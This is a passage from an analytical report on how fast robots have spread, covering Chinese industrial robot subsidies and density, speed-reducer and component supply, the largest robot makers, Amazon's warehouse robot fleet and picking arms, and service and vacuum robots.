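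There is some evidence of waste among robot makers too. Subsidies provided 40% of the net profits of four listed Chinese robotics companies in 2016. The number of registered companies with "robotics" in their names rose from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, doubling every year from 2013. Yet Chinese-owned firms made only 37,800 industrial robots in 2017, or about six for each company registered two years earlier. Some of those companies must have sold software or service robots, but many probably existed mainly to collect grants.

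This evidence doesn't show how much money China wasted. Cheng and colleagues knew of no systematic data on robot subsidies, and the headline amounts are unreliable. Guangdong reportedly set up a $150 billion fund for automation in 2015, about nine times what the world now spends on industrial robots in a year. The fund must have covered far more than robots, or the province never spent most of it.

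Subsidies for buying robots were therefore probably a secondary cause of the boom up to 2016. There is less evidence for later years. Support for electric cars may have increased robot sales more than support for robots did, because new car plants need robots whether or not the robots are subsidized. No study seems to have tested this.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robots at the centre of industrial policy and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan's timetable is fairly cautious. Humanoid robots are due to reach the market towards the end of the period, and the wide use of AI with ordinary industrial robots is expected to take five to ten years, the trade site Metrology News reported. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow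 by 5% to 10% a year through 2029. If it grew at the midpoint of that range, growth in the number of robots in use would slow from 16% in 2025 to about 12% in 2028.

### The largest stock and a middling density

China had 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, which ranked it only 19th in the world, Interempresas reported. Its density is low because it has about 121 million manufacturing employees, compared with about 13 million in the United States. To match Germany's density of 469, China would need 5.7 million robots, more than exist in the world today.

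The national average also combines places with very different rates of robot use. In Huizhou, an electronics centre in Guangdong, more than 20% of the firms that Cheng and colleagues surveyed had robots. In Qianjiang, a district of Hubei that makes clothes and leather goods, none did.

China aimed to have 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, three times the density reported for 2015. Its stock of robots almost quadrupled between those years, so it passed the target if we keep the old employment figure. On the current figures, it missed the target, with a density of only about 78 in 2020.

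Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, told The Robot Report that China would probably rise quickly from its lower revised position. If robot density grows 13% a year in China and 5% in the United States, China will catch up in about seven years.

### Whether China was unusually fast

China's growth looks less exceptional when we compare countries at the same stage of adoption. Japan went from about 0.8 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 1974 to 75 in 1985, by Tani's count. China went from about 0.6 in 2004 to 78 in 2020, assuming its manufacturing workforce was roughly as large then as now. A similar increase took Japan 11 years and China 16, even though the robots available to Japan were much cruder and more expensive.

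China went from 78 to 193 in five years, which would have taken the United States about 11 years at its 2004–2021 rate. China's rapid growth also lasted longer than Japan's. Japan's stock stopped growing in the 1990s at a few hundred thousand robots, whereas China, with more than ten times as many factory workers, still had plenty of room for more.

Because China started late, its factories could buy robots that foreign carmakers had spent decades improving. More than 80% of China's robots were imports between 2001 and 2012, according to Freeman and colleagues. The quality-adjusted price of these robots had already fallen by more than 70% since 1990. But other countries could buy the same robots, and the next table compares four countries that had few robots in 2004.

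| Country | Installed in 2004 | Installed in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,493 | 354,000 | 25% |
| India | 369 | 10,500 | 17% |
| Brazil | 208 | 4,300 | 16% |
| Mexico | 877 | 5,200 | 9% |

All four grew faster than the United States, where installations rose by about 6% a year, so a late start probably helps, but it does not explain why China did so much better than the other three. Mexico is the clearest example. It has a large car industry and easy access to American suppliers, but its installations have fallen for three years in a row. China most likely leads because it combined mature machines with fast-rising wages and an enormous expansion of the industries that use robots most.

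China's record is therefore poor evidence of a general speed limit. Japan's early growth was faster, and most late starters grew more slowly. Using China as the model for a new technology also means selecting a country already known to have succeeded. A forecaster in 2005 who weighted these four countries equally would have expected growth of about 17% a year, the average of their rates.

China's growth rate is also hard to apply to the whole world because of supply. In 2004 China bought so few robots that manufacturers worldwide could meet a 40% increase in its purchases by raising output only 1.5%. Today they would have to raise output by almost a quarter to meet the same percentage increase.

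## Who makes industrial robots and how fast output can grow

Most robot arms have a motor and a set of gears at every joint, and the gears are among the hardest parts to make. These gears, called speed reducers, turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 3 newton metres can turn a joint half a revolution per second with a torque of 300 newton metres, minus friction losses.

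Ordinary gears have too much play for this, because even a tiny error in a joint's angle grows along the arm.

Small robot arms mostly use strain-wave gears. A thin steel cup with 200 teeth on its outside sits within a rigid ring with 202 teeth on its inside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The cup bends twice per motor turn, or 3.6 billion times in 10,000 hours at full speed, so it needs very good steel and very accurate machining. Heavier joints use cycloidal gears, in which a lobed disc rolls around inside a ring of pins and many lobes share the load.

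Two Japanese companies have long led the market for robot reducers, Harmonic Drive Systems in strain-wave gears and Nabtesco in the larger type. Nabtesco puts its share of reducers for medium and large robots at about 60%. During the robot boom of 2017 and 2018, robot makers waited months for reducers. The gear makers expanded, and then robot sales fell by about a tenth in 2019. Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive have since become serious competitors in strain-wave gears. One Chinese gear maker cut its prices by 29% between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that these gears were no longer scarce in China.

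The motors are servo motors, each with a sensor that measures its exact position. Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan and Inovance of China make their own. The motors' strong magnets contain rare-earth metals, most of which China refines, and in 2025 China began to require export licences for several of them. Large robot makers also design their own controllers but buy the chips.

Final assembly is the easier part to expand, and Fanuc uses its own robots for much of it. The integrators who build the arms into work cells are usually local firms, and a country can have many of them without making robots. The Robot Report noted that the United States imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe but has many integrators.

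### The largest makers

Fanuc has made more industrial robots than any other company. Its robot sales rose 15% to ¥378.6 billion, about $2.5 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to Fanuc (2026). Robots accounted for 44% of its revenue, and most of the rest came from servicing, machine-tool controls and other factory machines.

ABB's robot business is about the same size. It had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, an operating margin of 12.1% and some 7,000 employees, according to the business news site Verdict. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing of the business's planned sale, calls it the world's second-largest robot maker and counts more than 430,000 ABB robots installed. If all of them are still running, they would make up just under 9% of the world's stock.

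The federation valued all robot installations at $16.7 billion, so Fanuc and ABB each have very roughly 14% of the market by value. ABB's actual share is probably a little lower, because its revenue includes services and other equipment.

The Swiss company ABB still owned its robotics business in early November 2026, although it had agreed to sell the business to SoftBank. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025) gives a price of $5.375 billion and an expected completion date of mid-to-late 2026, subject to approval in the European Union, China and the United States. China's office for reviewing foreign investment then prohibited the purchase. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, cites a Financial Times report that officials were worried about robot data going abroad to train AI models.

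Yaskawa's robot sales are roughly $1.5 billion a year. Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, bought most of the shares of the German robot maker Kuka in 2016 and 2017 and the rest in 2022. Kuka's revenue has been close to €4 billion a year since 2022, but this is a poor measure of its robot output because Kuka also builds whole production lines and automated warehouses.

Estun and Inovance are the largest robot makers founded in China. Both started in motion control, the motors and electronics that drive machines, and later began making whole robot arms. Each had roughly a tenth of the Chinese market in 2024, which would be somewhat under 30,000 robots each.

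### How Chinese makers won half of their home market

Chinese makers' share of the robots installed in China rose from about 28% in 2014 to 57% in 2024. The number they supplied annually grew from around 16,000 to 170,000, an average increase of 27% a year. Foreign makers' annual installations in China also tripled, to about 125,000, but their share fell because the total market grew fivefold.

Price was probably the main reason. Much of the growth came from electronics and metal companies, many of which needed a cheap arm for a simple job more than the speed and reliability that car plants pay for. Chinese makers could also buy more of their parts locally as domestic gears and motors improved. Component shortages in 2021 and 2022 probably helped them too, because long waits for foreign robots gave customers a reason to try a local brand.

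Chinese makers' share of robot installations in China slipped to 55% in 2025. They installed 15% more robots there than the year before, while foreign suppliers installed 27% more, Xinhua reported. Demand from the car industry may explain much of the foreign suppliers' growth. China's car industry bought 21,700 more robots than in 2024, and if foreign makers supplied all of these, they would account for almost two thirds of that growth. The published figures do not break down suppliers' sales by industry, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

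The share also depends on whether the federation counts Kuka as Chinese or foreign, which it does not explain in its press releases. If Kuka sold 20,000 robots a year in China and was counted as foreign, reclassifying it as Chinese would raise the Chinese share by almost six percentage points.

### Why China's official output is so much higher

China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that the country produced about 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than three times the number that Chinese makers installed at home. Part of the gap arises because the bureau counts all robots made in China, including those from the factories of foreign companies such as ABB, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kuka.

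However, this cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every robot installed in China that year had been made there, 261,000 would be left over. Exports cannot account for them either, since all other countries together installed only 247,000 robots, many of them made in Japan and Europe. The bureau must be counting machines that the federation leaves out, or counting some machines twice. It probably includes wheeled carriers and simple two-axis loaders, and it may count a bare arm twice if both the manufacturer and a company that sells it as part of a larger system report it.

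The gap already existed in 2017, when official output was about 131,000 but Chinese-owned firms made only 37,800 robots. The official series greatly overstates how many robots the world can make each year. It may also misstate the growth rate, if output of the extra machines it counts has grown faster than output of robot arms.

### How fast output has grown

Robot makers keep few finished robots in stock relative to their sales, so installations are a good guide to output. The next table shows several periods of growth.

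| Robots | Number per year, start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2009–2010 | 60,000 to 120,600 | 101% |
| World, 2013–2016 | 178,100 to 294,300 | 18% |
| World, 2008–2022 | 113,000 to 553,000 | 12% |
| World, 2024–2025 | 542,000 to 603,000 | 11% |
| Chinese makers' home sales, 2014–2024 | 16,000 to 170,000 | 27% |

Output doubled in 2010 because makers already had the factories, which had produced 113,000 robots in 2008 and were half idle in 2009. Installations rose by about another 38% in 2011, to about 166,000. They rose by about 30% in 2021, after the pandemic, again partly because makers had spare capacity. The growth rate from 2008 to 2022 is a better measure of how fast the industry has built new capacity, since both were peak years. At that rate, 12% a year, output grows tenfold in 20 years. At the Chinese makers' rate, it would take less than ten years.

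In April 2017, Fanuc announced a factory that would open 16 months later, in August 2018, and raise the company's capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017). The added 60,000 robots a year equal a tenth of the number installed worldwide in 2025.

Fanuc planned to open the factory in less than a year and a half, but it needed four or five years to grow into it. It made its 500,000th robot in late 2017 and its 750,000th in July 2021, an average of 5,800 a month, which its old capacity could have covered. If the new plant opened on time and could run at its full rate from the start, Fanuc used only 58% of its capacity over those years. In mid-2021 it was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to IFR's *Fanuc produces 750000th robot*, so more than a quarter of the capacity was still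 idle. Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Major milestone* (2023) reported that Fanuc reached one million robots in September 2023, which implies an average of about 9,600 a month since July 2021.

### Orders and shortages in 2026

Makers now have more orders than they can quickly fill. In April to June 2026, Fanuc's orders for all products rose 37% from a year earlier to a record ¥281.9 billion (Chiang, 2026, *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook*). That is nearly a third more than its average quarterly sales in the previous year. In answers to investors, Fanuc attributed part of the gap between orders and sales to longer waits for components. It said supply was tight across the industry, for mechanical parts as well as chips and other electronics.

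*四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (JARA, 2026), the Japan Robot Association's quarterly statistics, shows the same thing for its members. From July to September they received orders for 67,003 machines, 36% more than a year earlier, but made only 51,414, an increase of 8%. Orders exceeded output by 30%, compared with less than 4% in the same quarter of 2025.

Some of those orders are probably ones that customers would otherwise have placed later. Suppose a carmaker uses 100 robots a month and orders them three months ahead. If delivery times lengthen to four months, it has to order an extra month's supply to keep its projects on schedule. It orders 400 robots that quarter instead of 300, although it uses no more robots than before. If every customer faced the same one-month delay, orders could jump about as much as they did in Japan. Fanuc acknowledged that customers sometimes order early when waits grow,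 and said it could not tell whether orders would stay so high. But Japanese orders have risen for nine quarters in a row, which early ordering alone is unlikely to explain.

The value of Japan's production rose by 26%, more than the number of units, because the average machine became more expensive. According to JARA's breakdown by use, about a tenth of the machines shipped place components on circuit boards. Demand for these machines is strong, but the federation does not count them as robots. Without them, Japanese factories ship about 45,000 robots every three months, more than a quarter of the world market.

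### The industry beside car making

The robot industry is small. Its annual sales are $16.7 billion, which is what a carmaker would earn by selling 600,000 cars at $28,000 each. About 600,000 robots were installed in 2025, while the world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, or 150 for every robot.

The difference in materials is even larger. A small arm weighs less than 30 kg and the largest weigh more than a tonne. If the average is 250 kg, a year's robots weigh about 150,000 tonnes. At 1.5 tonnes each, a year's vehicles weigh 135 million tonnes, about 900 times as much. Ten times as many robots would need only about 1% of the material that goes into vehicles, so the supply of steel and aluminium would not limit production. The comparison is less useful for precision parts, because a factory that casts engine blocks cannot simply switch to making strain-wave gears.

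### What limited growth, and what could limit it next

Weak demand held back robot production for most of the past 35 years. Prices fell for decades, sales stagnated through most of the 1990s, and Fanuc's new factory took years to fill. If supply had been the main limit, prices should have risen and factories should have run close to capacity. Supply held back sales in 2017 and 2018, in 2021 and 2022, and in 2026. Each time, parts were short, and makers could still increase output, but more slowly than customers wanted.

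This record cannot show how fast production could grow if demand were much stronger, because makers have rarely had a reason to expand as fast as they could. Assembly would probably not limit growth, because ten factories like Fanuc's could double world output, and companies could build them at the same time.

Reducers would be harder to scale up. If the average industrial robot needs five, the world uses about three million a year for industrial arms. Humanoid robots compete for similar parts. A humanoid with 25 powered joints needs five times as many joint drives as an industrial arm, so making a million humanoids a year would take about eight times as many as now go into all the industrial robots made each year. Some designs use simpler gears or screws, which would ease the shortage of reducers but not of motors and magnets. Investment in machining has begun to respond. Fanuc told investors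 that machine-tool makers in China were ordering more of its controls partly because of demand for humanoid parts, along with parts for AI data centres and electric vehicles.

Robot makers also compete with data centres for chips. They buy too few to have much influence over chip manufacturers, but chips are a small part of a robot's cost, so robot makers could outbid many other buyers if robots were profitable enough. Magnets carry a political risk because one country's licensing office can delay shipments, whatever price a buyer offers.

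For ordinary factory robots, integration may be the slowest part to expand. If it costs about $30,000 per robot, as the American estimates from the early 1980s imply, and an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, each robot takes 500 hours of engineering. At that rate, 600,000 robots a year require 150,000 full-time workers, and six million would require 1.5 million. The true numbers are probably lower, since many robots go into rows of identical cells. But engineers take years to train, and a tenfold increase in five years would require growth of 58% a year, faster than in the boom of 1974 to 1984. Robot makers could expand that quickly only if each new robot needed far less engineering than it does now.

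## Mobile robots in Amazon's warehouses

In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company whose low wheeled robots carried shelves around warehouses. By mid-2025 Amazon had deployed a million robots, equal to about a fifth of the number of industrial robots in the world's factories. The IFR doesn't count most of Amazon's robots as industrial robots because they have wheels and no arm.

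### How the Kiva system works

In an ordinary warehouse, workers spend much of their time walking between shelves. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes the Kiva system, in which robots bring the shelves to the workers. The goods sit in pods, which are movable shelving units arranged in a grid. Each robot finds its position by reading markers on the floor.

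When a customer orders a toothbrush, central software chooses a picking station at the edge of the grid and a pod that holds a toothbrush. A robot drives under the pod, lifts it off the floor and carries it to the station. A worker there takes out the toothbrush and anything else on the pod that other customers have ordered. The robot then carries the pod to an empty space, usually not the one it came from. Restocking works the same way, except that the worker puts items into the pod.

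The software also directs traffic so that robots do not collide or block one another. It updates the picking plan every minute as new orders arrive. Amazon spreads each product over many pods, so the software can choose which pod to get it from. If a robot travels 60 metres to deliver a pod, the distance per item falls from 60 metres to 20 when the worker takes three items instead of one.

In 2017 Amazon introduced a new picking algorithm that cut the distance robots traveled per item by 62%. Its buildings then needed 31% fewer robots, which saved half a billion dollars by 2020. The number of robots needed fell less than the distance, presumably because robots also spend time lifting pods and waiting at stations. In 2025 Amazon introduced an AI model for directing robot traffic, which it expected to make travel 10% more efficient, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches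 A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025).

The robots that carry pods depend on a floor grid built for them. Amazon keeps people out of the grid, so the robots seldom meet anything unexpected. A technician who goes in to pick up a fallen item wears a vest whose radio signal makes nearby robots slow down and steer away. Proteus, a newer robot that moves wheeled carts, can travel among people, but the pod-carrying robots still work inside the grid.

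### From 1,000 robots to a million

Amazon had 1,000 robots in 2013 and over a million in more than 300 buildings by mid-2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The figures for the years in between come from the company's occasional announcements and from press reports. Amazon gave no clear new total for 2018, 2020 or 2024.

| Date | Amazon's robots |
|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1,000 |
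| End of 2014 | 15,000 |
| End of 2015 | 30,000 |
| End of 2016 | 45,000 |
| Late 2017 | 100,000 |
| Mid-2019 | 200,000 |
| 2021 | 350,000 |
| Mid-2022 | 520,000 |
| Late 2023 | 750,000 |
| Mid-2025 | 1,000,000 |

From the end of 2014 to mid-2025, the fleet grew by an average of 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Starting a year earlier would raise the average to 82%, but only because the first 1,000 robots were a small base. The growth rate has fallen steadily, although Amazon has added more robots each year.

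| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Robots added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 to end of 2016 | 256% | 0.5 years | 15,000 |
| End of 2016 to mid-2019 | 82% | 1.2 years | 62,000 |
| Mid-2019 to mid-2022 | 38% | 2.2 years | 107,000 |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2025 | 24% | 3.2 years | 160,000 |

Even the latest growth rate of Amazon's fleet is more than twice that of the world's stock of industrial robots, which has grown 11% a year since 2019. But when industrial robots were few, their number grew nearly as fast as Amazon's fleet, by 44% a year from 1974 to 1984.

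There is no firm figure for the size of Amazon's robot fleet in 2026. In November, Koetsier (2026) put it at well over a million and "maybe even 1.5 million" in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*. To reach 1.5 million, Amazon would have had to add robots more than twice as fast as in the previous three years. It would have had about 1.35 million if the fleet had grown by 24% a year, and about 1.2 million if it had added 160,000 robots a year. The 1.5 million figure may come from an earlier forecast. The Independent reported in 2025 that Amazon, which had 1.56 million workers, expected to have as many robots as human workers by the end of 2026.

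All these counts come from Amazon, and nobody outside the company checks them. The early counts covered only the robots that carry pods, but BTW Media points out that the one million figure combines robots that follow a grid with arms that sort parcels, and that some types work in only one building.

Amazon also said it had "deployed" its millionth robot, so the million could include robots it has since scrapped. If robots last ten years, this would make little difference, because Amazon had so few in 2015. If they last five, the roughly 275,000 deployed before mid-2020 would be gone, leaving about 725,000 in use.

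### Why the fleet grew so fast

The most important reason is probably that Amazon could repeat one design. Factory robots usually need a different cell for each customer's task. Amazon's million robots work in about 300 buildings, or roughly 3,300 per building, and most do the same job. Even if Amazon had spent $1 billion on engineering the system, that would be only $1,000 per robot. Integration cost about $30,000 per factory robot, according to the estimates from the early 1980s.

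Amazon was also the only customer that had to be convinced. According to Allgor and colleagues, it was unclear in 2012 whether the system would work well enough at Amazon's scale to justify the investment. The first robotic building opened in 2014, and the new algorithm's success helped persuade the company to make robots standard in new warehouses. These warehouses hold 40% more goods in the same storage area, so the robots save on buildings as well as wages.

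The pod carriers are also simple machines. They have wheels and a lift, and never have to grip a product. In 2017 Amazon introduced Hercules, which could lift about 567 kg, was a third lower than its predecessor and had half as many parts, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months.

We can roughly estimate each robot's price from the savings from the 2017 algorithm. Amazon had about 200,000 robots in 2020 and would have needed about 290,000 with the old algorithm. It saved half a billion dollars by not buying the extra 90,000, or about $5,600 per robot. The true price may be higher, because some of the 200,000 probably worked in other kinds of buildings. But it is almost certainly well below the $31,000 that an average industrial arm costs without its gripper or fixtures.

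A breakdown also causes less disruption than it would on a car-body line. If one of 3,300 robots stops, the software can send another and route traffic around the stopped one.

Amazon needed many new warehouses anyway because online shopping was growing quickly, especially during the pandemic. Its workforce grew from under 90,000 in 2012 to a peak of 1.6 million in 2021. As in China's new factories, robots could be installed in the new warehouses without interrupting an existing operation. In June 2026 Amazon announced a €10 billion programme for its European warehouses, along with an upgraded mobile robot that responds to spoken or written requests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

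Finally, Amazon makes its own robots, at sites near Boston, so it can plan production around its warehouse construction and does not pay a supplier's profit margin. Making its own robots mattered less than repeating the same warehouse layout, because factory robot makers have often had spare capacity but too few buyers.

### Warehouses that Amazon does not own

Before Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, Kiva had other customers, including the retailers Staples, Walgreens and Gap. Amazon then stopped selling the system to new customers and let existing contracts run out, so companies that already used the best-known warehouse robot needed a replacement.

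Several rivals replaced Kiva as suppliers within a few years. Quiet Logistics, a warehouse operator that depended on Kiva robots, developed its own and spun the project off as Locus Robotics. Former Kiva executives founded 6 River Systems in 2015. In China, Geek+ started the same year and sold robots that carried shelves much as Kiva's did. Amazon's withdrawal probably delayed other firms by a few years, but it also created a market for competitors, and Amazon's success drew attention to the idea.

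Some of the new robots require less rebuilding of the warehouse. A Locus robot drives to an ordinary shelf and waits for a worker to put the item into its bin. It finds its way with sensors and a map, so the warehouse can keep its existing shelves and floor. But workers still have to walk among the shelves, although less than before.

These robots have spread much more slowly than Amazon's. Geek+, one of the largest suppliers, had delivered somewhat more than 50,000 robots in total by the end of 2024. Amazon adds that many in about four months. There is no good current figure for the share of warehouses that use mobile robots. The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses had no automation to support their workers and only 5% were automated. The share with robots must have risen since then, but is probably still below half.

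Many warehouses are small or rented, and logistics companies often run them under contracts of only a few years. If a robot system takes five years to pay for itself and the contract lasts three, the operator has good reason to keep using people. Amazon runs its own warehouses and can expect to use a building for much longer.

### Picking arms

Amazon still relies mainly on people to take products off the shelves, because gripping varied objects in a crowded space is much harder than moving a pod. It has made the most progress with robotic arms that handle sealed packages.

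Robin, Amazon's first robotic arm, picks packages from a pile on a conveyor and puts them on mobile robots for sorting. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour et al., 2023) describes one version, an ordinary Fanuc industrial arm with eight suction cups. Its software uses a model trained on about 395,000 earlier picks to estimate each possible grip's chance of success, and the arm tries the grip with the highest estimate. The Robin fleet handled up to five million packages a day.

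Li and colleagues compared this model with hand-written rules, such as taking the highest package first. Each method made about 1.16 million picks. The model succeeded 93.73% of the time and the best set of rules 92.28%, so the model failed about a fifth less often. A version of the system succeeded on 98% of more than 200 million packages in regular use, so the test conditions were probably harder. Even a 98% success rate would mean 100,000 failures in five million picks a day, which Amazon can tolerate because the arm can often try again. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) describes a method that reduced missed picks further by adjusting each grip before the arm moved.

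Sparrow, which Amazon introduced in 2022, picks individual products from open containers. Amazon said at the time that Sparrow could handle about 65% of Amazon's product range. Huxiu reports that a warehouse in Houston has used it since 2023 to consolidate leftover stock, so that full containers go back into storage. This is easier than picking from pods, because the arm reaches in from above and nothing covers the opening.

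One version of Vulcan puts products into the pods, and the other takes them out. The pods have elastic bands across the front to stop goods falling out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first of these versions stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The next table shows the outcomes of 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
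|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stored, but kept for another attempt | 9.3% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other faults, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.2% |

The robot was therefore almost as fast as a person but made too many mistakes. Amazon's workers store more than 14 billion items a year, and its engineers want Vulcan to handle 80% of items. If each robot stored 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day, that would take only about 6,900 robots. But at the error rates in the table, they would drop nearly 500 million items a year and damage more than 30 million. People drop and damage items too, so not all of these errors would be additional. Still, Hudson and colleagues say the system is commercially viable only if damage is very rare.

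Vulcan also needs human help. A worker checks the incoming items, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds three robots at once. Together the three robots store 672 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as one person working by hand. This comparison excludes the labour needed to deal with dropped items and repairs.

Picking is harder, because the robot must find one particular item. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a trial that began in October 2024. Software first analyzed images of the shelves and sent the robot only requests that seemed feasible. From January to March 2025, the robot received 6,561 of these requests, attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, or 91% of attempts but only 71% of requests. Most of the rest failed before the arm touched anything, because the robot could not identify the item or find a safe way to grip it.

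These failures are more disruptive than Robin's because another robot has to carry the pod to a person, which adds a trip and can cause congestion. The system performed far worse before the advance check was added, when it was unable to plan more than 60% of picks. The trial was also small. The station ran for about six hours on weekdays and handled just over 12,000 requests in six months, or roughly 15 per hour of operation.

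Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of its products, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the work it does. In May 2025, Vulcan was in use in Spokane, Washington, and on trial in Hamburg, with more sites planned for 2026, according to Hogg (2025). On an earnings call in 2026, Amazon said it expected to more than double its number of robotic arms that year, Huxiu reports.

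In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms at one workstation. By February 2026 the company had stopped using it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon said it would use the underlying technology elsewhere.

### Staff per building

Allgor and colleagues write that Amazon's robotic warehouses often employ more people than its other warehouses, because they handle more goods. For example, if robots cut the labour per item by 30% but the warehouse ships twice as many items, it needs 40% more workers.

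Across the whole company, however, the average number of employees per facility was at its lowest in 2025, according to the OECD's *Amazon's AI-Powered Robots Drive Significant Job Reductions in Warehouses* (2025), an AI-written summary of news reports. The Wall Street Journal put the 2024 average at about 670, the lowest in 16 years.

This is weak evidence that robots replaced people, because Amazon has opened many small delivery stations. If it had one warehouse with 2,000 workers and one delivery station with 200, the average would be 1,100 per site. Opening two more 200-worker stations would lower the average to 650 without anyone losing a job.

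Packages per employee, another widely reported figure with a similar problem, rose from 175 in 2015 to 3,870 in 2024, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Reaches One Million Robots and Unveils DeepFleet AI Model*. Warehouse robots could not have made workers 22 times as productive. The figure counts only packages that Amazon ships itself, and in 2015 Amazon still gave most of its deliveries to companies such as UPS.

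Comparisons within one building would be more useful. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents about Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which uses many more robots than older sites. According to the documents, the warehouse had needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without the automation, and the reduction could reach half as Amazon added more robots. The first figure is an estimate by Amazon's planners, and the second is a forecast.

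New technical jobs replace only some of the old ones. At one robot-heavy warehouse, about 100 of 2,500 employees oversee robots, Silicon Canals reports. Amazon still plans to have more than 1,000 workers at a new $536 million robotic warehouse in Australia, according to *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026).

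## Service robots outside factories

People bought 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, nearly seven times the number of industrial robots in the world's factories. Nearly all of these consumer robots do household chores, mainly cleaning floors. Professional service robots, which need a trained operator, sold in much smaller numbers. The table combines the federation's count of factory robots with its service robot figures, which come from LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

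| Robots sold or installed in 2025 | Number | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 603,000 | +11% |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| – of which transport and logistics | 117,500 | +21% |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | +57% |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | +37% |

Sales of all medical robots, including surgical ones, rose by 19%.

Indoor sites closed to the public, such as warehouses and factories, were the most important market for transport robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. Most of the other professional service robots sold that year were for hospitality (42,000), professional cleaning (25,000) and agriculture (19,500), according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

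### What the survey leaves out

The 2025 figures come from 238 suppliers, while the federation knew of 944 the year before. The federation does not scale up the results to cover the rest, so Müller advises readers to treat them as a minimum. The survey also excludes military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones. Amazon added about 160,000 warehouse robots a year between 2022 and 2025, more than the survey's worldwide total for transport. The survey must therefore miss at least some of the robots Amazon builds for itself.

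The sample changes every year, so comparing one edition with the next is risky. IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) counted more than 205,000 professional robots for 2023. The next edition counted 199,000 for 2024 and called this an increase of 9%, which implies only about 183,000 for 2023. For consumer robots, the latest growth rate implies sales of 25 million in 2024, more than the 20.1 million counted in the previous edition. Growth rates within one edition are therefore more reliable than a series pieced together from several, and only very large changes over many years mean much.

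### Robot vacuum cleaners

UNECE reported that robot vacuum cleaners went on sale at the end of 2001 and that households had bought at least a million by the end of 2004. IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) put 2008 sales at 940,000. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) put 2018 sales of robot vacuums and floor cleaners at over 11.6 million, which implies growth of about 29% a year.

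The early machines succeeded with very little intelligence. The Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched in 2002 for about $200, drove until it bumped into something, turned and drove on. If a robot wanders at random and sweeps a total area k times the size of the floor, it covers a share of about

1 − e^(−k)

A robot that cleans a strip 20 cm wide at 30 cm per second sweeps 20 square metres in under six minutes. If it moves at random, it cleans some spots more than once, so it would cover 63% of a floor that size in that time and 95% in about 17 minutes. A car plant could not use a welding robot that missed one spot in twenty, but a missed patch of carpet can be cleaned the next day. The cleaning robot is also too light to do much harm when it hits a chair leg, and its owner can pull it out if it gets stuck under the sofa.

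iRobot once had more than 80% of the world market, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. Chinese rivals such as Roborock then adopted lidar, a laser sensor that lets the robot map a room and clean it in neat rows, so that it need not cover the same ground three times. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took it over.

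iRobot's co-founder, Colin Angle, mostly blamed its bankruptcy on a Chinese market that favoured domestic products (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘It’s a cage match’*). *Roomba maker files for bankruptcy, weighed down by debt and tariffs* (Selyukh, 2025) also lists debt, tariffs and a failed merger with Amazon. Tariffs can only have hastened the bankruptcy, because iRobot had warned in March 2025 that it might not survive, before the broad American tariffs of April. Consumer robot sales rose by more than a third that year, so weak demand was not the problem. iRobot still had 42% of the American market when it filed (Liebergall, 2025, *Roomba bites the dust*). The $1,000 Roomba it launched in July 2026 has lidar (Davis, 2026, *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*).

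### Milking robots

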